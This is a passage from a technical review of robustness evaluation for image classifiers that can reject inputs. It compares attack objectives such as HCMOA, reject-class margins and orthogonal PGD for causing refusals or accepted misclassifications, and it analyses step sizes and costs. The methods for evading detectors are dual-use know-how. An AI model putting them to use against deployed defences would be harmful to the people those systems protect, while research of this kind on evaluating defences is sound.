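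Suppose the evaluator measures the robust error with rejection for this image at a budget of 0.6, and no accepted mistake is in range. The image passes at α = 0.25, where the inner radius is 0.15, but fails at α = 0.5, where the inner radius is 0.3.

In the same model, an ordinary attack can skip the inputs that the rule rejects. With a budget of 0.9, the attack that lowers the correct class's probability as far as possible ends at a margin of −1.6 and a confidence of 0.832, which the rule accepts. An evaluator who checked only that endpoint would report no refusals, even though the nearest rejected input is at a radius of 0.153. Confidence is lowest, at 0.5, where the margin is zero, which is inside the neighbourhood rather than at its edge.

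### Causing a refusal without changing the label

LCIA does not require the predicted class to stay the same. For a confidence threshold above one half, adding that requirement would not remove any image from the list of failures. On the straight line from a correctly classified image to a neighbour with a different predicted class, the correct class must tie with another at some point, and at a tie neither can have a probability above one half. Just before the tie, the classifier still predicts the correct class, but its confidence is already below the threshold, so the rule rejects the input.

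By this argument, if an evasion search has found an accepted wrong answer, the line from that input back to the clean image must pass through a refusal. The evaluator can find the refusal in a few bisections by narrowing down the point where the label changes. If the refusal lies outside the smaller radius αε that applies to rejection searches, the evaluator still needs a separate search closer to the image.

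In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) describe an attack that makes a network more confident in its wrong predictions than in its right ones without changing the predicted labels. Accuracy stays the same, so an evaluation that reported only accuracy would miss the attack. They demonstrated it on ImageNet classifiers, using softmax confidence, two methods that average several predictions, and a network with a built-in option to abstain. Under this attack, a classifier with a confidence threshold could reject images it would have classified correctly and accept images it misclassifies.

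In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2026) consider attackers who try to raise a network's uncertainty to make the system unavailable, or lower it to let doubtful inputs through. They argue that training against misclassification also protects the uncertainty estimates, without a separate defence. The small increase for TRADES under LCIA fits that argument, but CCAT is a reason not to extend it to every method that trains on perturbed images.

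### Entropy and margins can rank inputs wrongly

An evaluator might replace confidence with another measure of doubt, such as entropy, −Σ *h*<sub>*i*</sub> log *h*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the probability is spread evenly. With two classes, entropy rises exactly when confidence falls, but with three or more, both can rise together.

Suppose input P has probabilities (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) and input Q has (0.60, 0.40, 0), where the last value is negligible. P has an entropy of 0.927 and Q has 0.673, so a search that maximised entropy would choose P. But with a threshold of 0.61 on the highest probability, the rule accepts P and rejects Q. The search would report that it found no rejected input, even though it had already evaluated one.

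The smoothed LCIA objective makes the same mistake if τ is too small:

| Objective (higher is better for the search) | P | Q | Chosen input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.927 | 0.673 | P |
| Smoothed, τ = 1 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Smoothed, τ = 2 | 0.392 | 0.327 | P |
| Smoothed, τ = 4 | 0.474 | 0.466 | P |
| Smoothed, τ = 5 | 0.477 | 0.486 | Q |
| Smoothed, τ = 100 | 0.478 | 0.511 | Q |

Another candidate is the gap between the two largest probabilities, which errs in the opposite direction. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives one input a probability of 0.46 for the leading class and 0.06 for each of the other nine. The gap is 0.40, compared with 0.20 for Q, so a search for the smallest gap would choose Q. But at a threshold of 0.55, the rule accepts Q and rejects the other input. Closing the gap completely guarantees rejection when the threshold is above one half, but the evaluator may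 not be able to close it within the budget, and rejection may not require it.

The objective has to match the quantity that the rule compares with its threshold. Entropy is therefore a good objective if the rule rejects inputs with entropy above 0.8. This rule rejects P and accepts Q, but a search for low confidence would favor Q over P.

### An extra class for rejection

A network with an extra "reject" class rejects an input whenever that class has the largest probability, so there is no threshold to get below. For these networks, Chen and colleagues search for the nearby input that maximises the logarithm of the reject probability.

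Maximizing the reject class's probability is not equivalent to seeking a rejection. Suppose a classifier has two real classes, with the reject class listed last. With probabilities (0.55, 0, 0.45), the classifier answers because the first class has the highest probability. With (0.33, 0.33, 0.34), it rejects the input because the reject class has the highest probability, even though that probability is lower than in the first case. The search would therefore choose the accepted input over the rejected one.

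The margin between the reject class and its strongest rival repairs this:

$$z_{\text{reject}} - \max_{j \text{ a real class}} z_j$$

The margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the reject probability to the largest real-class probability, so it is positive exactly when the reject class is the most probable. It is −0.201 for the accepted input and 0.030 for the rejected one. The evaluator can smooth the maximum over the real classes with log-sum-exp, as in LCIA. At τ = 1, the smoothed margin is the log-odds of the reject class against all the real classes combined, which ranks inputs in the same order as the reject probability. The paper's objective is therefore equivalent to the margin with far too much smoothing.

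Once the reject probability exceeds one half, the reject class must win, so any refusal that the paper's search finds is genuine. But the search can miss some refusals, because with ten real classes the reject class can win with a probability only slightly above one eleventh. The two objectives can therefore disagree when the reject probability is between one eleventh and one half.

This affects how to interpret the losses of the network with a reject class, which stayed flat on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 as the penalty for refusals changed. Chen and colleagues searched for rejections on that network only by maximising the reject probability. The losses would stay flat if the network almost never refuses, but also if the search failed to find nearby inputs that it refuses. Repeating the search with the margin would help to tell these explanations apart.

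### Rectified confidence

Pang and colleagues learn a correction, *A*(*x*), that multiplies the confidence. Training pushes the product towards the true confidence, so the ideal *A*(*x*) is the true confidence divided by the confidence. This ratio is 1 when the prediction is right and less than 1 when it is wrong.

The product takes over the role of confidence in the rejection search, and Chen and colleagues maximise

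$$-\log A(x') - \log h_{\max}(x')$$

with the same smoothing of the maximum. As with plain confidence, the exact objective loses nothing, because some neighbour falls below the threshold exactly when the smallest product does. But the attacker now has two ways to lower the score. Suppose *A* is 0.95 on the clean 60 sign. The product is 0.95 × 0.844 = 0.80, which passes a threshold of 0.7. If a perturbation lowers *A* to 0.80 and leaves all the class probabilities unchanged, the product is 0.68 and the rule rejects the sign. LCIA on the confidence alone would have no reason to find that perturbation.

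Pang and colleagues prove that this kind of attack is limited where *A* is accurate. If *A* is within 0.05 of its ideal value and the confidence is above 0.526, the product is above one half for every correctly classified input and below one half for every misclassified one. An attacker who wants a correctly classified neighbour rejected at a threshold of one half must therefore either lower the confidence to 0.526 or find an input where *A* is off by more than 0.05.

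They suggest that *A* might be this accurate on roughly 70% to 90% of test images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The estimate is rough because it treats learning *A* as a twenty-class classification problem and assumes that its difficulty falls between that of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. It also covers only the test images, whereas an attacker chooses the neighbour where *A* is least accurate. They turn to classifiers with certified robustness for a guarantee over a whole neighbourhood.

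The next table compares the loss when refusals of perturbed images carry no penalty with the loss under the ramp with *t* = 2, for two adversarially trained networks at the budgets used in training. The difference comes from refusals alone, so this is one way to check whether the extra factor makes refusals easier to cause in practice.

| Dataset | Increase with plain confidence | Increase with rectified confidence |
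|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| SVHN | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

The increase is larger with rectified confidence on MNIST and SVHN, and about the same on CIFAR-10. These differences are small, and Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, on 1,000 test images, so the experiments need repeating. Pang and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks, but to get misclassified inputs accepted rather than to cause rejections.

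### Training against shifts in the evidence

Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training, which attacks the uncertainty estimate during training. Their network outputs the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities, where a standard classifier outputs a single list. It computes a non-negative amount of evidence for each class and adds 1 to each amount to get the parameters α₁ to α<sub>*k*</sub> (unrelated to the α that sets the inner radius). Their sum *S* is the total strength, and dividing each parameter by *S* gives the average class probabilities.

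Parameters of (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) both give average probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), but the larger parameters represent much more certainty about those averages. The paper's rejection rule applies a threshold to the entropy of the averages, which is 0.639 in both cases. An attacker who multiplied all the parameters by the same factor would change that certainty but not the rejection decision.

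If η<sub>*i*</sub> is the logarithm of α<sub>*i*</sub>, applying softmax to the η values gives the average probabilities. The η values therefore serve as logits, and an evaluator can search for refusals by maximising the entropy of softmax(η).

Sournac and colleagues train with an attack that has a broader objective, which is to maximise the discrepancy between the η values of the clean image and those of the altered copy. They measure this discrepancy with a modified form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Training then reduces the discrepancy while fitting the correct labels on clean images.

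A large discrepancy may not lead to rejection. Suppose η is (2, 0, 0) on the clean image, so the first class has an average probability of 0.787. Changing η to (1, 0, 0) lowers that probability to 0.576, and changing it to (3, 0, 0) raises it to 0.909. Both changes are the same size by squared distance, which they tried as an alternative when aligning the two sets of values, but only the change to (1, 0, 0) moves the input towards rejection.

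A small discrepancy limits what an attacker can achieve. If no η value changes by more than ρ, each parameter changes by a factor between *e*<sup>−ρ</sup> and *e*<sup>ρ</sup>, and so does their sum. Each average probability therefore changes by a factor between *e*<sup>−2ρ</sup> and *e*<sup>2ρ</sup>. With ρ = 0.1, a probability of 0.787 cannot fall below 0.644. Sournac and colleagues derive a similar bound for entropy and conclude that the decision cannot change unless the clean image is already close to the threshold. Using the bound as a guarantee requires knowing the largest possible change in the neighbourhood, but a gradient search gives only a lower bound on that change.

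They compared the method with six others on CIFAR-10, averaging results over four ways of augmenting the training images. Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of inputs that are both accepted and misclassified, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Across clean and attacked images, evidential training scored 6.52, against 7.68 for the strengthened version of TRADES, which had the best trade-off among the existing methods. Average accuracy rose from 70.29% to 71.84%.

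The improvement may not have come from the attack on the evidence. Replacing it during training with a plain attack on the classification loss improved AUGRC from 6.67 to 6.38, though average accuracy fell from 71.51% to 71.26%. Removing the term that aligns clean and attacked outputs raised AUGRC to 37.67 and cut accuracy to 20.11%. Perturbing the network's weights during training, a technique borrowed from earlier work, also helped, since AUGRC was 8.21 without it. These ablations used a single type of augmentation.

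The advantage also shrinks when every method uses the same rejection score. Sournac and colleagues used entropy and attacked with 100 steps of projected gradient descent. With one augmentation, evidential training scored 7.99 and the strengthened TRADES scored 8.49. With another, the scores were 8.08 and 8.59, and the strengthened TRADES had a standard deviation of 1.37 between training runs.

They want perturbed images that keep their correct label to remain "confidently accepted". A rejection search would test this, but their evaluation attacks try to cause misclassification instead. AutoAttack is especially uninformative here because, as Pang and colleagues point out, it returns the original clean image whenever it fails to change the class. Images that the classifier still gets right therefore keep their usual confidence. This probably explains why, in one of the ablation tables, confidence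 separates right answers from wrong ones better under AutoAttack than on clean images. The probability that a right answer ranks above a wrong one is 95.9% under attack and 83.6% without it. Maximising entropy around the correctly classified images would show how many of them an attacker could make the classifier reject.

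## Objectives that seek an accepted wrong answer

An evasion search must find an input that the classifier gets wrong and the rejection rule accepts. Attacks designed for classifiers that always answer optimize only for a wrong answer. They often end at inputs that the rule rejects, so an evaluator who relies on them will miss some accepted mistakes.

### Where an ordinary attack ends

Many attacks maximise the *cross-entropy*, −log *h*<sub>*y*</sub>, where *h*<sub>*y*</sub> is the probability of the true class. With two classes, this works well for an evasion search because all the probability that the true class loses goes to the one wrong class. With three or more, the lost probability can spread over several wrong classes without raising any of them above the threshold.

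Suppose a classifier has four classes, with the true class listed first, and the rule rejects when confidence is below 0.5. A search has reached two neighbours, U and V:

| Neighbour | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Wrong-class margin | Largest wrong probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 2.30 | 1.10 | 0.30 | Rejected |
| V | 0.30, 0.65, 0.03, 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.77 | 0.65 | Accepted and wrong |

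U has the higher cross-entropy, so an ordinary attack would return U and discard V, even though the rule accepts only V. The margin in the fourth column, which is the largest wrong logit minus the true logit, is another common attack objective, and it also ranks U above V.

More steps may not help, because the gradient of the cross-entropy raises each wrong logit in proportion to that class's probability. At U the three wrong classes have equal probabilities, so the gradient raises their logits equally and leaves them tied.

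Attacks that look for the smallest change that alters the class can stop before the rule accepts the wrong answer. DeepFool, for example, approximates the logits as linear and computes the smallest step that changes the class, so it stops just past a class boundary, where the confidence is at most barely above one half. In the linear example with a threshold of 0.8, it stops just beyond a radius of 0.5, but the rule doesn't accept the wrong answer until 0.847.

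### Raising one wrong class at a time

The remedy that Chen and colleagues use is the High Confidence Misclassification Outer Attack (HCMOA). For each wrong class *j*, it searches the neighbourhood for the input that gives *j* the highest probability:

$$x''_j = \underset{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \log h_j(x')$$

HCMOA then keeps the one of these inputs with the highest probability for its target class. In the four-class example, it would choose V, with a probability of 0.65 against 0.30. At U, a search aimed at the second class would break the tie by raising that class's logit and lowering the other three.

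On CIFAR-10 this takes nine searches per image. A single search for the largest wrong probability would take less computation, but it would begin by raising the probability of whichever wrong class started highest. On the clean 60 sign, it would begin with "speed limit 80", at 0.114, even if some neighbour would give "stop" a much higher probability than any neighbour gives "speed limit 80".

For thresholds above one half, the objective loses nothing:

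$$\text{some } x' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon) \text{ is accepted and misclassified} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \max_{j \neq y}\, \max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)} h_j(x') \ge \theta$$

If a wrong class has a probability above one half, the classifier must predict it, so reaching the threshold also guarantees a mistake. Lower thresholds, which are possible with more than two classes, don't guarantee this. For example, suppose the first of four classes is correct and the threshold is 0.4. HCMOA would rank (0.52, 0.48, 0, 0) above (0.20, 0.45, 0.20, 0.15), although the classifier is right on the first and accepts a wrong answer on the second.

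### CCAT under the stronger search

HCMOA is the stronger search that lowered CCAT's results on MNIST. CCAT's inventors had used a form of projected gradient descent with backtracking, which shortens a step that fails to improve the objective. Switching from that attack to HCMOA lowered CCAT's results much more on the other two datasets than on MNIST. The table gives CCAT's robust accuracy with detection in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last column combines HCMOA with AutoAttack and counts an image as a failure if either succeeds.

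| Dataset and budget | Backtracking attack | HCMOA | HCMOA and AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1 | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

At double the perturbation budget on SVHN, HCMOA found inputs that CCAT misclassified and accepted for more than 90% of the images. Under the backtracking attack, CCAT had seemed to lose less than two points when the budget doubled. That small drop had looked like evidence that its low confidence on perturbed images carried over to perturbations larger than those in training.

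The objective may not account for all of HCMOA's advantage over the backtracking attack. The backtracking attack took 1,000 steps from each of ten random starting points, or 10,000 steps per image. HCMOA took 200 steps from each of five random starting points for each combination of nine wrong classes and three step sizes, or 27,000 steps per image. Chen and colleagues describe the stronger attack as HCMOA "with attack step size enumeration", and they did not test the effects of the objective and the step sizes separately.

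HCMOA also missed some failures. On SVHN at the larger budget, AutoAttack found accepted mistakes on another 3.6% of the images, even though it optimizes only for misclassification. A search can miss the maximum even when its objective matches the rejection rule, so it makes sense to also run ordinary attacks and check whether the rule accepts the inputs they return.

### An earlier test of confidence thresholds

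*Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (Wu, Jang and colleagues, 2018) used nearly the same search five years before HCMOA, with which it shares three authors. It tested whether a confidence threshold could filter out the mistakes of an adversarially trained network. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that the network classified correctly, the researchers searched nearby inputs for the highest-confidence example of every wrong label and kept the one with the highest confidence overall. The network was trained with a radius of about 0.030.

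The table shows the percentage of images for which the search found a wrong answer that the rule accepted.

| Radius | No rejection | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.015 | 14 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.020 | 21.7 | 14.7 | 9 | 3.8 |
| 0.030 | 34.7 | 29.7 | 26.8 | 16.0 |

At a radius of 0.010, a threshold of 0.90 removed four fifths of the wrong answers, but at a radius of 0.030 it removed only about one seventh. Raising the threshold to 0.99 removed more of them at every radius, but the rule then refused about a quarter of the clean images, compared with 10% to 13% at a threshold of 0.90. The network had classified all of these clean images correctly.

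Rejection gave a normally trained network almost no protection. At a radius of 0.010, the search found a wrong answer for 99.3% of the images, and it still found an accepted wrong answer for 98.9% when the rejection threshold was 0.99.

Wu and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to help. If a neighbour gives some wrong class a probability of at least *p*, the true class has at most 1 − *p*, so the cross-entropy there is at least −log(1 − *p*). Let ρ be the cross-entropy at the worst neighbour of each image, averaged over all images. Only a limited share of the images can have a loss far above the average, which gives

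$$\Pr\big[\text{some neighbour gives a wrong class probability} \ge p\big] \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{-\log(1-p)}$$

With ρ = 0.5, for example, the bound is 72% for *p* = 0.5, 22% for *p* = 0.9 and 11% for *p* = 0.99. Training that lowers ρ therefore limits high-confidence mistakes much more tightly than low-confidence ones, many of which a threshold can remove. But the bound requires the true worst neighbour, which training only estimates by gradient descent. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is partly why the threshold had so little effect at 0.030. They also suspect that a neighbourhood of that size, which contains images close to random noise, is too large for training to control.

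Another experiment in the same paper shows how much such estimates depend on the search. It used a modified version of a different attack, by Carlini and Wagner, to look for wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 at a radius of 0.030, and found them for 26 of 300 images (8.7%). The paper inferred from this, with a stated probability of at least 0.9, that the true share for this network was no more than 18.7%. But the rejection experiment found such wrong answers for 29.7% of its images at the same radius, even though it used only images that the network classified correctly, which should be harder to attack. The 18.7% bound allowed for chance in the choice of images but not for attacks that failed to find an existing mistake.

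The threshold that Chen and colleagues used also helped little at the full training budget, raising an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy with detection from 47.6% to 50.0%.

### Treating rejection as a rival class

For a network with an extra reject class, Chen and colleagues run the same kind of search on every class except the true class and the reject class. Raising the probability of a wrong class lowers the combined probability of the other classes, but the search can still rank a rejected input above one that the network accepts and misclassifies. Suppose one input has probabilities of 0 for the true class, 0.45 for a wrong class and 0.55 for the reject class, so the network rejects it. A second input has probabilities of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, so the network accepts it and gives a wrong answer. The search would choose the first input because 0.45 is larger than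 0.40.

Laidlaw and co-author Soheil Feizi had already proposed an objective without this flaw. Writing *z*<sub>⊥</sub> for the logit of the reject class, they maximise

$$\max_{j \notin \{y,\bot\}} z_j \;-\; \max(z_y,\, z_\bot)$$

This objective is positive exactly when some wrong class scores higher than both the true class and the reject class. It is −0.20 for the first input above and 0.13 for the second. The ordinary margin attack subtracts only *z*<sub>*y*</sub> and treats the reject class as another wrong class, so it may produce an image that the classifier rejects.

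They tried three variations. The first subtracts the sum of *z*<sub>*y*</sub> and *z*<sub>⊥</sub> instead of the larger of the two. The second uses the ordinary margin for the first half of the steps and then switches to the new objective, and the third makes the same switch gradually. The last two attack the true class first and the reject class later, which is meant to keep the search from getting stuck at a poor solution. They also adapted DeepFool to account for the boundaries with both the true class and the reject class.

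On one CIFAR-10 network, which abstained on 30% of clean images, the attacks caused accepted mistakes at these rates:

| Attack | Images with an accepted mistake |
|---|---|
| Margin over true and reject classes | 27.1% |
| Sum of the two logits | 13.5% |
| Gradual change of objective | 28.7% |
| Switch halfway | 30.1% |
| DeepFool | 25.8% |
| DeepFool with both boundaries | 23.6% |
| At least one of the six | 35.8% |

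The exact margin alone would have missed about a quarter of the images on which at least one attack succeeded. The adapted DeepFool models the problem more faithfully than the plain version, but it did slightly worse on all eight networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison.

The sum did worst of the four gradient objectives on all of these networks. A search can also appear to make progress on this objective without changing what the classifier does, because lowering all the logits by 5 raises the objective by 5 but leaves every probability unchanged.

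In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) describe a classifier that feeds the outputs of several network layers into support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. The score for each class falls as an input moves away from that class's training examples, and the classifier rejects the input when no score exceeds a threshold θ. They describe rejection as an additional class whose score is always θ.

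They illustrate their attack with a two-dimensional problem. Three classes each occupy a region of the plane, and the classifier rejects points everywhere else. The attack starts from a point in one class and may move anywhere within a circle around that point. An attack that ignored the rejection rule might stop in the rejection region. Their attack minimises the true class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes, excluding the reject class, and here it ends in another class's region.

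The objective does not guarantee this result in general. Take a threshold of 0.5 and scores that need not add up to one. An input with a true score of 0.05 and a best wrong score of 0.45 has a gap of 0.40, but the rule rejects it. Another with scores of 0.40 and 0.70 has a gap of only 0.30, yet the rule accepts the wrong answer. Using the threshold as the reject score in Laidlaw and Feizi's formula gives

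$$\max_{j \neq y} s_j - \max(s_y, \theta)$$

which is −0.05 for the first input and 0.20 for the second. The same formula, with probabilities as the scores, repairs HCMOA for thresholds below one half.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sotgiu and colleagues found that the rejection rate rose with perturbation size while perturbations were small. With larger perturbations, the classifier could no longer detect the attacked images because they came to resemble genuine members of the wrong class. This attack could use the larger perturbations to cross the rejection region, whereas an attack that stopped at the first change of class would have gained little from them.

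### Rectified confidence

Against the rectified confidence of Pang and colleagues, with its learned correction *A*, Chen and colleagues maximise, for each wrong class *j*,

$$\log A(x') + \log h_j(x')$$

and keep the best result. At a threshold of 0.7, suppose one neighbour has a wrong-class probability of 0.95 and *A* = 0.30, and another has 0.80 and *A* = 0.95. HCMOA would choose the first, but its product is 0.285 and the rule rejects it. The second has a product of 0.76 and gets through.

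This objective adds two terms, one that rewards the network's confidence in the wrong class and one that rewards a correction that leaves that confidence high. Their relative weight doesn't have to be chosen, because the rejection rule multiplies the two numbers. A separate detector usually doesn't determine this weight.

### When a separate detector decides

Some systems use a classifier to choose the class and a second model, the *detector*, to decide whether to accept the input. Let *c* be the true class's logit minus the largest wrong logit, so the classifier is wrong when *c* is negative. Let *g* be the detector's score, which is negative when the detector accepts the input. An evasion search looks for an input that makes both *c* and *g* negative.

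The traditional approach is to minimise a weighted sum, *c* + λ*g*, where λ sets the importance of fooling the detector. Suppose the neighbourhood contains three candidates:

| Neighbour | *c* | *g* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.5 | −6 | Accepted but correct |
| L | −6 | 0.5 | Wrong but rejected |
| M | −1 | −1 | Accepted and wrong |

M has a lower sum than K only if λ is below 0.3, and a lower sum than L only if λ is above 3.33, so no weight gives M the lowest sum of the three. Minimising the larger of *c* and *g* does select M, because the larger is −1 for M and 0.5 for K and L.

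Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call cases like K and L *perturbation waste*, because the attack has used its perturbation budget to satisfy one condition by a wide margin while the other still fails. They add that a weight suited to the end of a search may be wrong at the beginning, so the evaluator might have to change it during the search.

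The *selective* attack works on one condition at a time. It lowers the classification loss until the classifier predicts the target class, then lowers the detector's score. If a detector step undoes the misclassification, the attack goes back to lowering the classification loss. This removes the need to weight the two objectives against each other, but their gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step can undo the previous one.

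Each step of the *orthogonal* attack targets one condition, and the attack removes the part of the step that would affect the other. Suppose the direction (1, 0) most improves the classification objective and (−0.6, 0.8) most improves the detector objective. A step of length one in the detector's direction would undo 0.6 units of progress on classification. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.8), which improves the detector objective by 0.64 and leaves the classification objective unchanged, provided the step is short enough for the gradients to stay roughly constant. If the two directions are exactly opposite, nothing remains and the attack cannot move.

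The paper describes a step orthogonal to the other gradient, which requires subtracting from the chosen gradient its projection onto the other. Read in the usual notation, the printed formula instead subtracts the other gradient's projection onto the chosen one, which leaves a vector parallel to the chosen gradient. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), a paper on adversarially training detectors, repeats the formula in this form.

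Bryniarski and colleagues tested the attacks on four published detectors. In each case, the protected classifier's accuracy fell to zero and the detector did worse than random guessing. One of the four, the Honeypot defence, trains a network with deliberate weaknesses and then flags inputs whose internal activations resemble those that the weaknesses produce. A one-step attack on the classifier alone cut its accuracy from 87% to 6%, but the detector could almost always tell the attacked images from clean ones, with a score of 0.994, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

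Its designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time at a budget of 0.01. Bryniarski and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the classifier predicted a randomly chosen wrong class and the detector accepted the image. With the detector set to flag 5% of clean images, the selective attack succeeded on 99.8% of images and the orthogonal attack on 100%. With a much stricter detector that flagged half of all clean images, the rates were 50.5% and 93%. (Their text claims more than 99.9% even at this setting, but their table does not support it.)

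Alternating between the two conditions was therefore enough at a realistic threshold, and the orthogonal steps mattered mainly when the detector was very strict. The results are weaker evidence of how either attack compares with a weighted sum, because the 2% comes from the designers' own evaluation and the Honeypot comparison doesn't include a weighted sum with a carefully tuned λ.

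## Running the search

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works the same way for any of these objectives, whether the evaluator is looking for an input the classifier rejects or one it misclassifies and accepts.

### One search, step by step

For a neighbourhood measured in the L-infinity norm, a search goes as follows.

1. Choose a starting point in the neighbourhood, either the clean image or the clean image plus random noise.
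2. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value by a fixed step size η in the direction that improves the objective.
4. Project the result back into the neighbourhood. Any value that has moved too far from its original returns to the nearest allowed value, as does any value below 0 or above 1.
5. Apply the classifier's actual rejection rule to the new image, record the outcome, and go back to the second step.

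Writing *F* for an objective to maximise and *P* for the projection, each step is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla F(x^{(k)}))\big)$$

The search uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the pixels move by the full step even where the gradient is tiny. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, re-tested a published detector that had kept 77% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with raw gradients. With normalised gradients and 100 steps, its accuracy fell to 1%.

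Take an invented image with two grey pixels, both at 0.5, and a classifier with two classes. Let *a* and *b* be the changes to the two pixels, and let the margin between the correct class and the other be

$$m = 2 - 2a + b - 12ab$$

With a threshold of 0.7, the rule rejects when *m* is between −0.847 and 0.847. The search uses a radius of 0.3 and a step size of 0.1. Since *m* is positive throughout this neighbourhood, lowering it lowers the confidence. The gradient of *m* is (−2 − 12*b*, 1 − 12*a*).

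| Step | *a*, *b* | *m* | Confidence | Gradient of *m* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 2.00 | 0.881 | −2, 1 | Correct class |
| 1 | 0.1, −0.1 | 1.82 | 0.861 | −0.8, −0.2 | Correct class |
| 2 | 0.2, 0 | 1.60 | 0.832 | −2, −1.4 | Correct class |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.758 | −3.2, −2.6 | Correct class |
| 4 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.707 | −4.4, −2.6 | Correct class |
| 5 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.650 | | Reject |

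The first step raises *a* and lowers *b*. The second raises both, because the product term reverses the effect of *b* once *a* exceeds 1/12. The fourth step would take *a* to 0.4, but the projection returns it to 0.3. Applying the formula for linear models at the clean image would have given (0.3, −0.3) in one step, but the confidence there is 0.898, higher than on the clean image.

### Step size, momentum and starting points

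This search fails with a step size of 0.3. It jumps from the clean image to (0.3, −0.3), where both gradient entries have changed sign, so the next step leads back to the clean image. The search keeps alternating between these two points, however many iterations the evaluator allows.

Momentum breaks the cycle. At each step, the search adds the new gradient to 0.9 times the running total of the earlier ones, then moves each pixel in the direction opposite to the sign of the sum. The second gradient, (1.6, −2.6), plus 0.9 times the first, (−2, 1), gives (−0.2, −1.7). Both values are negative, so the search raises both pixels and reaches (0.3, 0). One more step takes it to the rejected corner.

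A smaller step also avoids the cycle, but it may leave the search stuck near a poor starting point. Starting from (−0.1, −0.2) with a step size of 0.1, the search reaches (−0.3, −0.3) in two steps and stays there. The confidence at that corner is 0.772, lower than at any neighboring point but still above the threshold. The rule rejects the opposite corner, but the search can find this only from a different starting point.

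Chen and colleagues use momentum of 0.9, 200 iterations and five random restarts, and also try starting from the clean image. The clean image is a sensible start for finding a nearby refusal, but a deterministic search that starts only there follows just one path. For the random starts, they draw a random direction and scale it so that the largest pixel change is equally likely to be anything from zero to the budget. If they instead changed each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values independently by a random amount within the budget, the largest change would exceed 99.9% of the budget about 95% of the time, so almost every start would lie at the edge of the neighbourhood.

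They repeat the whole search with three step sizes: 0.1, 0.01 and 0.005 on MNIST, and 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001 on the other two datasets. These suit the full budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) but are large for rejection searches close to the clean image. At α = 0.01, the radius on CIFAR-10 is about 0.0003, a third of the smallest step. If every pixel moves by the full step, the search can only jump between the extremes of the neighbourhood. This does little harm if the network is nearly linear over such a short distance, but scaling the step sizes with the radius would be safer.

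*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size during the search. It starts with a step of twice the budget. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check improved the objective, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. It does the same if the best value has not improved since the last check and the step size was not changed at that check.

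In attacks on 43 networks with cross-entropy as the objective, Auto-PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the fixed-step version that was most often the best. Replacing cross-entropy with a new objective lowered Auto-PGD's average to 48.53%. Changing the objective therefore helped more than improving the step-size schedule.

More iterations do not make up for a bad step size. Croce and Hein found that the objective usually levels off after a few iterations of fixed-step PGD, so the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that random starting points are a poor use of computation, and that an attack with a limited number of iterations should spend fewer of them on the images that are hardest to attack. This allocation brings the overall failure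 rate closer to its true value for the same computation, but gives weaker evidence about the images on which the search stops early.

### What a search costs

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With 200 steps, five random starts and three step sizes, one objective needs 3,000 steps per image. If the clean start is added as a sixth start, the total is 3,600.

Trying every wrong class as a target multiplies the number of steps by nine on a dataset with ten classes, bringing the evasion search for a confidence threshold to 27,000 steps per image. Chen and colleagues use 1,000 test images, which would take 27 million steps. The same settings on a dataset with 1,000 classes would need about 3 million steps per image. Croce and Hein reduce the number of steps by targeting only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image, but this risks missing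 a class whose score starts low and rises quickly.

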